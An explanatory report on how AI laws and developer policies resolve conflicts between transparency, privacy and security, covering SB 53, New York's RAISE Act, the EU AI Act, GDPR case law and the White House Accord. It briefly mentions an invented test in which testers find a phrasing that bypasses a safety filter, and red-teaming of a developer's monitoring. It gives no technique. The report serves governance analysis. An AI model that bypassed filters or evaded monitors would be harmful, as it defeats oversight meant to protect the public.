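# How AI governance resolves conflicts between transparency, privacy and security

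## What is disclosed, to whom, and why the goals collide

AI governance consists of the laws, technical standards and company policies that steer how organisations build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it works through disclosure, which means giving information to someone outside the organisation that holds it. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026), California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and to submit quarterly summaries of the risk from models they use internally. Other laws require a public account of training data, which is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Developers also publish a good deal voluntarily.

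The goals conflict because the same information can serve readers with opposite aims. A description of a safety filter lets a critic judge the filter and an attacker plan a way around it. Records of user conversations show how people use a chatbot, but also contain whatever those people confided to it.

### The three goals

An organisation is transparent when outsiders can find out what it does and check what it says about itself. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, calls for information that is "available, shareable, legible, and verifiable". The report treats transparency as a means to accountability, so a disclosure has little value if nobody can use or check it. It also cites low scores from a 2024 index of 14 major developers, which averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% for openness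 about measures against risk and 15% for openness about what their models did once in use.

Privacy is a person's interest in controlling who learns what about them. In AI, the people concerned are mostly those who appear in training data and those whose conversations are stored in user logs. De-identification, the removal of names and other details that tie a record to a person, makes recognition less likely but doesn't always prevent it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, recount how researchers identified individuals in supposedly anonymous data from AOL, Netflix and population registers after the data had become public and could no longer be withdrawn.

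Security is the least precise of the three terms. Hall and colleagues borrow a definition from engineering, where security means making systems that stay reliable despite "malice, error, or mischance". This is too broad to settle a dispute over a particular document, and in AI the word covers at least three concerns.

Security covers three concerns. The first is protecting the developer's own systems, above all the model weights, which are the numbers learned in training and let whoever holds them run and alter the model. The second is misuse, where someone with ordinary access gets the model to help with a crime or a weapon. The third is national security, which concerns what hostile states can learn or do. A developer can secure its servers well and still have a model that any patient user can get to help with an attack.

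A case from 2026 shows that the national concern can arise separately from the other two. In April, Anthropic gave selected US firms early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic's terms already barred companies controlled from China and Russia. He compares the effect to an export control because it distributes a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, which has little to do with how secure Anthropic's servers are.

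### Trade secrecy is a separate interest

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Companies often cite security when defending such secrets, perhaps because public safety is a more appealing justification than market share. The legal scholar Peter Swire distinguished the two reasons for secrecy in a 2006 article. As Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* summarises it, an organisation deciding what to reveal has a "security motive" and a "competitive motive", which should be assessed largely independently. For example, an organisation may have a strong commercial reason to hide something that would be useless to an attacker.

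A workable test is to ask whose access to the information would cause harm. In an example from Charnock and colleagues, a rival could learn about a developer's research strategy from the share of computing power it devotes to its internal models, but an intruder would learn very little. They also give the opposite case, the set-up of the developer's internal monitoring, which would be more useful to an intruder than to a rival. They further distinguish the training methods that shape a model's behaviour, whose disclosure generally reveals no specific weakness, from the monitors and classifiers that catch violations, whose disclosure may.

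Some items, most obviously model weights, fail the test on both counts. Some harm arises only if customers or officials read the document. A developer whose stress tests show weak safeguards has a reason to withhold the results, which Charnock and colleagues call reputational risk and which is separate from security and trade secrecy.

### Who receives the information

The possible recipients run roughly from widest to narrowest:

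- the public, which includes journalists, customers, competitors and attackers;
- vetted researchers, whom the developer or an official body admits after checking who they are and what they plan to do;
- contracted evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test models or check safety claims under an agreement with the developer;
- courts, which see what bears on a dispute, along with the opposing party and its experts;
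- regulators, which receive reports under a legal duty and can act on them.

The order is only approximate, since a court filing may become public and a regulator may share a file with other agencies.

Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors allocate capital, governments write and enforce rules, and civil society groups press for the protection of people, so a benchmark score that helps a researcher may be useless to them. Bommasani and colleagues would often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics are frequently the first to notice harm. Disclosures aimed at a narrower audience would lose these readers.

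Giving selected outsiders access can also help a developer find security flaws. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluator METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic could hardly have given everyone that access. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, likewise lists "transparent and tiered disclosure" among the conditions for progress in estimating AI risk.

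A narrower recipient removes a conflict when the harm depends on a particular reader, and when the arrangement really does keep that reader out. Most fears about attackers and competitors are of this kind. Other conflicts survive:

- A user whose conversation an evaluator reads has still lost some privacy, even if no one else ever sees it.
- Confidentiality limits public embarrassment, but, as Charnock and colleagues concede, it cannot stop a regulator from finding the developer's practices inadequate. (That is arguably the purpose of telling the regulator.)
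- Each recipient holds another copy that someone can steal. Bommasani and colleagues see little risk in giving commercial secrets to government, on the assumption that the government keeps them safe.
- Where the worry is national security, a foreign regulator may itself be the reader whom the developer's home government wants to exclude.

### When disclosure helps the defender

Even full publication does not necessarily favour attackers. Computer security specialists say "there is no security through obscurity", while soldiers learned in the Second World War that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* describes how Swire tried to reconcile the two in 2004 by asking separately how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. The combinations of answers give four situations.

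| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain: publication changes little | Open source: publish |
| Much help to attackers | Military: keep secret | Information sharing: the effects compete, so the choice of recipient matters |

Swire argues that secrecy is usually less useful in computing than in war because attacks on computers can be repeated. A hidden trap works well against the first attack, but if attackers can easily probe a firewall or a mass-market program thousands of times, they learn what the owner was hiding, and secrecy gives little protection. Publication also helps defenders when they are numerous and scattered and no one can reach them privately or order them to act. An army, by contrast, knows who its defenders are and can command them.

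Hall and colleagues trace the computing tradition to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures the system. They grant that hiding a design makes an attack somewhat harder, but they think it is a mistake to rely on secrecy, because the flaws remain and fewer people are looking for them. The usual practice in this tradition is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and the public after a delay for repairs.

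The evidence on software broadly supports that practice. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws disclosed in a limited way, and reports that full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. Mosk finds that firms with access to Mythos more than doubled their published vulnerabilities relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points from a starting rate of 1.4%, and the number exploited did not change. The setting was favourable, though, because the firms could repair their own code, and Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the repairs.

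Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought AI researchers had borrowed the lesson too quickly. In their framework, publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and could not have got it otherwise. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it themselves. Who falls in that zone depends on the form of the disclosure. A scientific insight helps strong groups, working code helps weaker ones, and weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will publish anyway, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

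How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether a remedy exists and can spread. A software patch may take weeks to write but can then install automatically. Some biological viruses have no vaccine, and when a researcher showed in 2003 how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one, the only complete fix was to replace the lock system. Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI misuse closer to the lock example. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. Detection tools offer limited help because attackers can train against them. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing does in computer security.

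Earlier work on disclosure dealt with research papers and text generators, and the models of 2026 make the question harder. When a model finds flaws in software, the established reasoning about patching applies directly. That reasoning does not extend to a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, because there is no flaw to patch. The useful distinction is therefore probably between hazards that someone can repair and those that no one can, and AI presents both.

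The software case also weakens when flaws become easy to find. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study of AI release, argues that as AI drives the cost of searching for flaws toward zero, an adversary will find the flaw with or without disclosure. Timing the disclosure carefully then protects nobody, and the defender's remaining advantage is having a newer model than the attacker.

Hall and colleagues, who generally favor openness, add two difficulties that security never faced in the same form. Private training data helps determine how an AI system behaves, so an outsider cannot fully examine the system without examining the data. A published test can also lose its value, because developers may tune their models to score well on it.

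### The California report's optimism, tested

Bommasani and colleagues are more optimistic than much of this theory. They accept that trade-offs exist, but argue that AI companies are "not at the Pareto frontier", the point beyond which gaining more of one goal means giving up some of another. They therefore think developers can reveal much more while giving up little or nothing. They say privacy is "overwhelmingly not an issue" for the disclosures they discuss, and that general facts about risks can be public without endangering anyone. They make exceptions for company-internal training data, detailed usage data and concrete vulnerabilities.

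The claim holds up well against their own list of subjects, which covers data acquisition, safety practices, security practices, testing before release and effects after it. A developer can say that it licensed a body of text without publishing the text, or that it watches for insider theft without describing the alarms. It can break down usage by industry without quoting a user. Charnock and colleagues reach a similar result when they pick four disclosures with large benefits and small burdens: which worrying behaviours a developer monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ in capability from its public ones, what safeguards it applies to the internal models, and what proportion of changes to its training pipeline human experts review and how they do so. A developer can outline all four without naming a person or revealing a working attack.

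Checking these reports is harder. Bommasani and colleagues want policy to "trust but verify", but Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders can seldom confirm such a report without access to the models and systems behind it. A developer could understate its risks without readers knowing. Anyone verifying the outline would need to see the logs, prompts and configurations that the exceptions cover, so the exceptions, though few, include much of the evidence. The California argument is a good answer to a company that refuses to publish anything, but it gives less help in deciding who should see the unpublished material.

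Its confident claim that "security through obscurity" will not work for AI also goes further than Shevlane and Dafoe's argument justifies. The claim applies well to flaws that a developer can fix, but poorly to a recipe for a toxin.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer tests a new model by asking sixty volunteers without laboratory training to plan one step in making a dangerous toxin. The half allowed to use the model make far fewer errors. The testers also discover a phrasing that gets past the filter meant to block such requests. The full record of the test contains the questions, the answers, the phrasing, the filter's settings and the volunteers' names.

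| Recipient | What it must decide | What it needs to know | Harm this version could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to trust the developer and the model | The broad field, the size of the effect, what the developer changed and what danger remains | Tells attackers that the model is worth trying |
| Vetted researchers | Whether the method supports the result | The test design, the scoring and harmless sample questions | May let a dishonest reader reconstruct the task |
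| Contracted evaluator | Whether the finding and the repair are real | The questions, answers and phrasing, and access to the model with and without the filter | A leak hands over a working method |
| Court | Whether the developer broke a duty | Who knew what and when, and the evidence in dispute | Filings may reach the public or a competitor |
| Regulator | Whether to restrict the model or warn others | The severity, the models affected, the state of the repair and supporting evidence on request | A central file attracts hostile states |

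The phrasing and the toxin answers are in the same file but call for different treatment. The phrasing resembles a software flaw. The developer can repair the filter and then describe the problem, but it should warn other developers before doing so because, as Bommasani and colleagues note, such a trick often works on several models. The toxin answers remain dangerous over time because repairing the model does not change what they would teach a reader. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a proposal for documenting AI systems, makes a distinction that applies here. Evaluation methods and high-level hazards go to the public, while test prompts, filter thresholds and recipes for bypassing safeguards stay in trusted channels.

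The developer should remove the volunteers' names from every version unless a particular question depends on who took part. Restricting the names to the evaluator would mean fewer people see them, but the evaluator doesn't need them. If the developer wants to withhold even the size of the effect on security grounds, it should have to explain how an attacker would use that number, because a customer or regulator could make good use of it.

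## Finding the rule that applies and what it puts first

The rules that bind the developer in that example determine whether it has to explain itself. Most rules on AI contain a ranking rule, which establishes which goal takes priority when transparency, privacy and security conflict. It is often a single clause deep in the text, but it usually matters more than the opening statement of purpose.

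A reader has to know which laws apply before looking for the clause that says which interest comes first. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act uses the same thresholds for models developed, deployed or operating in the state. The EU AI Act of 2024 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has no size threshold, so a small lender that scores applicants by computer may have substantial duties under it even if California's law doesn't apply.

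### National security as an exclusion

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers a chatbot that a company sells to both banks and an army. According to the Act's preamble, a military system also becomes subject to the Act if it is put to civilian use.

Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, which non-European countries can also join, a state "shall not be required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests. Those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law. The convention does not cover national defence.

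An exclusion puts security first by removing the duty to disclose altogether. Nobody has to record a reason for secrecy, keep a full version or tell the public that something is missing, unless another law requires it. In California, by contrast, national security is only a reason to remove part of a document, and the developer must publish the rest.

To use the European exclusion, a private developer would have to show that the system itself has no use outside the excluded purposes. Having sensitive test results is not enough. The exclusion therefore mainly benefits governments and the contractors that build for them.

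### Publication with listed exceptions

SB 53 makes publication the default, requiring large developers to post a framework that covers catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. With each new model, developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

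The ranking rule, which follows those duties, allows a developer to make redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. The developer must then "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

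Several things follow from this wording:

- Trade secrecy has the same rank as public safety. If a redaction is necessary to protect a trade secret, the law does not ask how much the public loses by it.
- Privacy is missing from the list. A developer that wants to remove a person's details has to rely on some other federal or state law that protects them.
- The developer makes the first decision, and no official automatically receives the full text.
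- Redaction is optional. A developer that would rather publish a trade secret may do so.

The attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. An excessive redaction could presumably make a document non-compliant, and the evidence should still exist because of the five-year retention rule. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which ought to deter a developer from cutting so much from a report that the rest is misleading. All of these provisions depend on someone suspecting a problem first.

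New York has copied the clause almost word for word. New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), a section of the state code that takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same grounds for redaction, the same duty to describe and justify it, and the same five-year period. It requires slightly more of the underlying document, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Under the New York law, a developer that redacted most of a testing method would have trouble arguing that it had described the method in detail.

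The resemblance is recent, so older summaries of the RAISE Act can mislead. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes an earlier text that allowed redactions to protect "employee or customer privacy", which the current code does not include as a ground. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), that earlier text also gave state officials the unredacted protocols on request and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill that replaced it, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lowers the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removes the right to request the unredacted protocols.

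The amended act authorises the state office that administers it to consider further publication and reporting requirements, including one that developers send their frameworks to the office. New York could therefore still tighten its rule by regulation, without a new statute.

Illinois adds an independent audit requirement for large developers. Governor Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the requirement the first of its kind. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it was signed, says the developer publishes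 a summary of the findings and a copy of the audit report, with redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, and public and national security. The attorney general and the emergency management agency receive the redacted report. The developer keeps the unredacted copy for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years.

An outsider checks the developer's compliance, which is more than California or New York provides. Oddly, though, the officials who might act on the findings get the same redacted version as everyone else.

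### Should trade secrecy have equal rank?

In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) criticised the state bills shortly before California's became law. He accepted that AI companies have valuable secrets, but objected that the bills resolved every conflict in favour of those secrets and included no procedure for testing whether a trade secret claim was genuine.

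The legal definition of a trade secret is broad enough to make this a serious worry. Even the fact that a developer is pursuing a certain capability could qualify. Hattingh imagines a developer that invents an efficient safety test, which rivals could copy once they knew its basic premise. The developer might lawfully remove the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge the test's quality. A weaker trade secret claim may also stand because nobody challenges it.

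Hattingh proposed two changes. The first would forbid trade-secret redactions of information "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. A developer could still withhold the same information on public safety or national security grounds. The second would have developers submit their redactions to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the developer and considering other ways to disclose the substance. He points to federal rules on hazardous chemicals, under which companies must defend their claims and members of the public can petition for a challenge.

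Neither SB 53 nor New York's amended act has an equivalent of either change. New York has moved away from his position, because the version he discussed at least let officials ask for the full document.

Hattingh also thinks that delay makes mandatory disclosure harder to defend under the Constitution. US law treats trade secrets as property, so a company may claim that forced publication takes its property without compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld such a claim for pesticide data that Monsanto had submitted under a promise of secrecy, but rejected it for data submitted after the law had withdrawn the promise. A federal appeals court went further in 2002 and protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists because of a long tradition of secrecy. Hattingh fears that today's permissive AI laws will lead companies to expect similar secrecy.

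The Monsanto ruling is less alarming than he suggests for information that companies have not yet produced, because a state can change the terms in advance. The tobacco ruling supports his worry better, and it gives legislators a reason to add a public-interest exception early, even if they expect to use it rarely.

Developers can apply the existing clauses quickly, without asking a regulator's permission for each report, and a short list of grounds is more predictable than an open-ended weighing of interests. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But speed only requires that the developer decide first, so the decision can still be checked afterwards.

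### Full disclosure to the authority, a summary for the public

The EU AI Act lets regulators see information that the public cannot. A company that provides a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models. The company cannot refuse on the grounds of trade secrecy. Article 78 obliges the officials and others who apply the Act to protect the information they receive, including trade secrets and source code, as well as public and national security interests. Authorities may ask only for data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers, and they must protect it against intrusion.

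This confidentiality has limits. Article 78 preserves the exceptions in the EU's trade secrets directive, which protect journalism and the exposure of wrongdoing in the public interest. Anyone may also ask the Commission for a document under the EU's general access law of 2001, under which an "overriding public interest in disclosure" can outweigh commercial interests but not public security. An applicant may still face a long dispute, since European courts sometimes presume that whole categories of regulatory files are confidential.

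The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies the same division to the most capable models. The code is voluntary, and signatories can use it to show compliance with the Act. They give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, which they may redact only where national security law requires it. They publish a "summarised version" of these documents only where this is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are risks large enough to affect the EU market or society as a whole. They may remove material from the published version if it would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

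In California, the public is entitled to a document with visible redactions and some reason for each. In the EU, the public may get only a summary, which can omit a subject without showing that anything is missing, but officials can compare the summary with the original. The EU's approach is probably better for someone worried about exaggerated trade-secret claims, provided the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives, but it may well be worse for journalists and academics.

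### Balancing case by case

Some rules leave the ranking open until a dispute arises. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to be publicly transparent about how they carry out their safety pledges, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They also said they should share more detailed information with trusted actors, such as their home governments, as appropriate.

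On paper, this standard is more demanding than SB 53. Besides showing that something is a trade secret, a company must weigh the commercial harm of disclosure against the benefit. But the company makes that comparison itself, it need not publish its reasoning, and no court reviews its decision. Because it has an interest in the outcome, it may release much the same documents as it would under a laxer standard.

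The EU Court of Justice gave judges a role in balancing transparency against trade secrecy in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. She asked how the company had assessed her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, but the company invoked trade secrecy.

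The court first held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but the company might meet it by telling her how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. Companies can often do that without revealing their algorithms, which removes much of the apparent conflict with trade secrecy.

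Where a real conflict remains, the company must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access that would endanger a trade secret, but the court held that EU law does not permit such a general exclusion.

The procedure can be set out in four steps:

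1. The person asks for an explanation of the decision.
2. The company explains as much as it can and identifies what it considers protected.
3. It hands the protected material to the authority or court, which examines it without passing it to the person.
4. The authority or court decides whether the person gets all of it, some of it or a different explanation.

The ruling changes who decides between transparency and trade secrecy, and requires the company to show the secret to someone before relying on trade secrecy. It does not put transparency first. It covers only a person's right to information about an automated decision made with their data, so a citizen cannot use it to obtain an unredacted safety framework.

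Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give a general reason for taking the decision away from the company. They treat those who make automated decisions as agents of the public, with interests that may differ from the public's. Such an agent may claim trade secrecy to protect an innovation or to hide a biased or careless system, and an outsider cannot tell which from the claim alone. They therefore want judges and regulators to start with information that is easy to disclose, such as error rates and how errors are distributed across social groups. Lopsided results would create a presumption in favour of further disclosure, which the company could rebut.

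The main practical weakness of case-by-case review is the time and money it takes. A regulator cannot examine every algorithm, and most rejected customers will not spend years in court over a phone contract. Error rates would give the regulator some idea of where to look. This method suits credit scoring and hiring better than catastrophic risk, because a regulator can count wrongful rejections but cannot wait for enough catastrophes to calculate a rate.

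### Frameworks with no fixed order

The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is a voluntary guide first issued in January 2023. It lists accountability and transparency, security and resilience, and protection of privacy among the characteristics of a trustworthy system, and warns that "tradeoffs are usually involved". It leaves organisations to decide which characteristic takes priority, based on the values at stake in the setting, and says they should do so in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable".

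The OECD's AI principles, adopted in 2019 and revised in 2024, call for responsible disclosure, respect for privacy, and robust and secure systems. The OECD describes the principles as "complementary" and states that disclosure should be "appropriate to the context".

Neither document is good authority for publishing or withholding a particular fact, because both can support almost any considered decision. They are useful for the process of deciding. A company that follows NIST should at least be able to produce a record of the options it weighed and why it chose one. A customer can also write the NIST framework into a contract, which can set the order of priority that the framework leaves out.

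### The developers' own policies

In their safety policies, the large developers mostly promise publication subject to their own judgement. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to release the scope of testing, the results for each tracked danger and the reasoning behind a major deployment. It may release these "redacted or summarized where necessary", for instance to protect intellectual property or safety, and it does not promise to describe each cut.

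Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten as version 3 in February 2026, commits the company to publishing regular risk reports covering the dangers of its models, the evidence and the safeguards. Anthropic can redact the public versions. In some circumstances, an outside reviewer gets a version with few or no redactions and comments publicly on the company's reasoning, so someone outside the company can judge whether the redacted material matters.

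The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more guarded. If a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with governments where this will help safe development. This sharing is subject to confidentiality and to considerations about proprietary and sensitive information. The commitment is weak and is mainly to tell officials, though the company also publishes reports on its models.

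These promises look unenforceable, but state law can change that. Under SB 53 a large developer that breaks its own published framework is liable to a civil penalty, and New York's act has the same provision. If a company puts its publication promise into the framework it posts under those laws, the attorney general can hold the company to it. The company can still rewrite the promise, but it must then publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days if the change is material. (A cautious lawyer may see this as a reason to promise less.)

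### What the White House Accord leaves private

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether systems behave as their designers intended.

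*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them. None of the four layers sends a report to the public or a government agency.

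The Accord needs no rule for ranking transparency against privacy and security, because it creates no duty to publish that could conflict with either. An auditor may see a great deal and tell the board that a safeguard is failing, but the board can keep the finding to itself. Mascellino notes that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as industry self-regulation with a vague reference to future "laws or regulations".

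Later steps added deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* covers a meeting between administration officials and the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies are to hire auditors by December 31, with standards for internal controls and board reviews due in January. A Chinese financial news summary, 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026), adds that the companies will publish a roadmap of technical controls for areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity by the end of the year. That roadmap would describe planned controls, not an auditor's findings about existing ones.

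Under a separate voluntary scheme, the administration also asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with officials before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | What must be disclosed | Grounds for withholding | Who decides first | Who sees the full version | Who can review the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
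| National security exclusions (EU AI Act, Council of Europe convention) | Nothing under these texts | The activity is outside the rule | The state, within the limits of the text | Whoever other law admits | Courts, on whether the exclusion applies |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework; risk summaries with each model | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, other federal or state law | Developer | Developer, which keeps it for five years | Attorney general, by suing a large developer |
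| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California | Developer | Developer, unless the state office adds a duty to submit | Attorney general, by suing a large developer |
| Illinois audit duty | Audit report and summary | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public and national security | Developer | Developer | State offices, which start from the redacted report |
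| EU AI Act and code of practice | Documentation to the AI Office; a summary to the public where needed | Towards the office, national security law; towards the public, safeguards and commercial sensitivity | Developer for the summary; authority for its own files | AI Office | Commission and EU courts |
| GDPR after *Dun & Bradstreet* | An explanation to the person affected | Trade secrets and other people's data, after balancing | Company, which must then submit the material | Data protection authority or court | Higher courts |
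| Seoul commitments | A public account of safety practice | Increased risk; disproportionate commercial harm | Developer | Trusted actors, as appropriate | Nobody formally |
| Developers' own policies | Test results, safeguards or risk reports | Safety, intellectual property and other sensitive matter | Developer | Developer and any reviewer it admits | Nobody, unless state law makes the promise binding |
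| White House Accord | Reports to a board committee | None needed, as there is no duty to publish | Company | Not specified; the board committee receives the reports | Nobody outside the company |
| NIST framework and OECD principles | What suits the context | No list | Organisation | Organisation's choice | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it |

### When two rules bind at once

A large developer is usually subject to several of these rules at once. Most apparent conflicts between them arise because the rules govern disclosure to different audiences. If the EU requires a full report for the AI Office and California permits a redacted one for the public, the developer can comply with both by preparing two versions. It should keep one complete original and derive every other version from it, or the versions may contradict each other.

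The next step is to check whether each clause requires something or only permits it. SB 53 permits redaction, so a developer that must publish a passage under another rule can do so without breaking California law. The stricter duty to disclose therefore prevails. But if a privacy statute or court order forbids publication, another law's permission to publish does not lift the ban.

A real conflict arises only when one rule requires exactly what another forbids, to the same audience. The developer then needs to know which rule has the higher legal rank, and several of these texts deal with that directly:

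- Valid federal law overrides state law in the US, and SB 53 says expressly that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.
- SB 53 also gives way where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. The New York bill contains no matching clause.
- EU law overrides conflicting national law, which is why the Austrian trade-secret rule failed in *Dun & Bradstreet*.
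- Duties under SB 53 and the RAISE Act are cumulative. Compliance with one of them does not excuse a breach of another law.

Suppose the developer in the earlier toxin test example sells the model in California, New York and the EU, and has signed the EU code. It can probably publish one report for both states that gives the size of the effect but, for public safety, removes the phrasing that defeats the filter. The report should say that the developer has removed a working method of attack. The AI Office receives the fuller model report.

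California's SB 53 allows redactions to comply with "any federal or state law", which does not obviously include the GDPR, so the developer may not be able to rely on this provision to redact the volunteers' names. But the law requires only summaries of assessments and results, so the developer can avoid the conflict by leaving the names out of the summaries.

Suppose a US agency paid for part of the test under a contract that forbids publication. California's law gives way if it strictly conflicts with the contract. In New York, the developer would have to rely on the national security or public safety ground, or argue that federal law overrides the state's. The EU code allows redactions that national security law requires, but an ordinary confidentiality clause may not count as such a law. The developer should therefore raise its disclosure duties before signing the contract, because otherwise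 it may have to give one government a document it has promised another to keep secret.

Where doubt remains, the developer should write down which rule it followed, why it could not satisfy both rules, and what it gave each audience instead. If the disputed passage can wait, the developer can publish the rest on time and ask the authority about that passage. Publication is hard to reverse, but missing a statutory deadline is also a violation, so withholding the whole document is rarely safe.

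### Amendments and federal pre-emption

Knowing the current version of a rule matters almost as much as knowing which rule applies. The RAISE Act is the clearest example, because it has been amended and a compliance memo from late 2025 would give the wrong grounds, fines and access rights. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that on November 17 the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the amended act, and that large developers must register by January 1. In Europe, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone duties for high-risk systems, so readers need the consolidated AI Act and its current timetable, not the 2024 text.

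In the US, the larger uncertainty is whether Congress will replace the state laws, which it has not done. 張 (2026), in *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查*, found no federal statute setting general rules for private AI systems as of November 4, 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order does not itself repeal a state statute. The White House (2026) National Policy Framework for AI was still a proposal in July. The Accord is voluntary and does not pre-empt any law.

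Local rules are a smaller complication. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that California and Illinois forbid local governments to regulate in this field, while New York's act does not address the question, so a developer there may one day face municipal rules as well.

A federal law may not change the ranking much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes state and international rules as converging on published safety frameworks, and the state laws as inspiration for a possible federal bill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would codify recent and pending state laws, and notes a bipartisan draft bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan in the same week. If Congress copied California's redaction clause unchanged, developers would have one rule instead of three, but officials still wouldn't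 routinely see what developers had removed.

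## Proving a claim without handing over the underlying data

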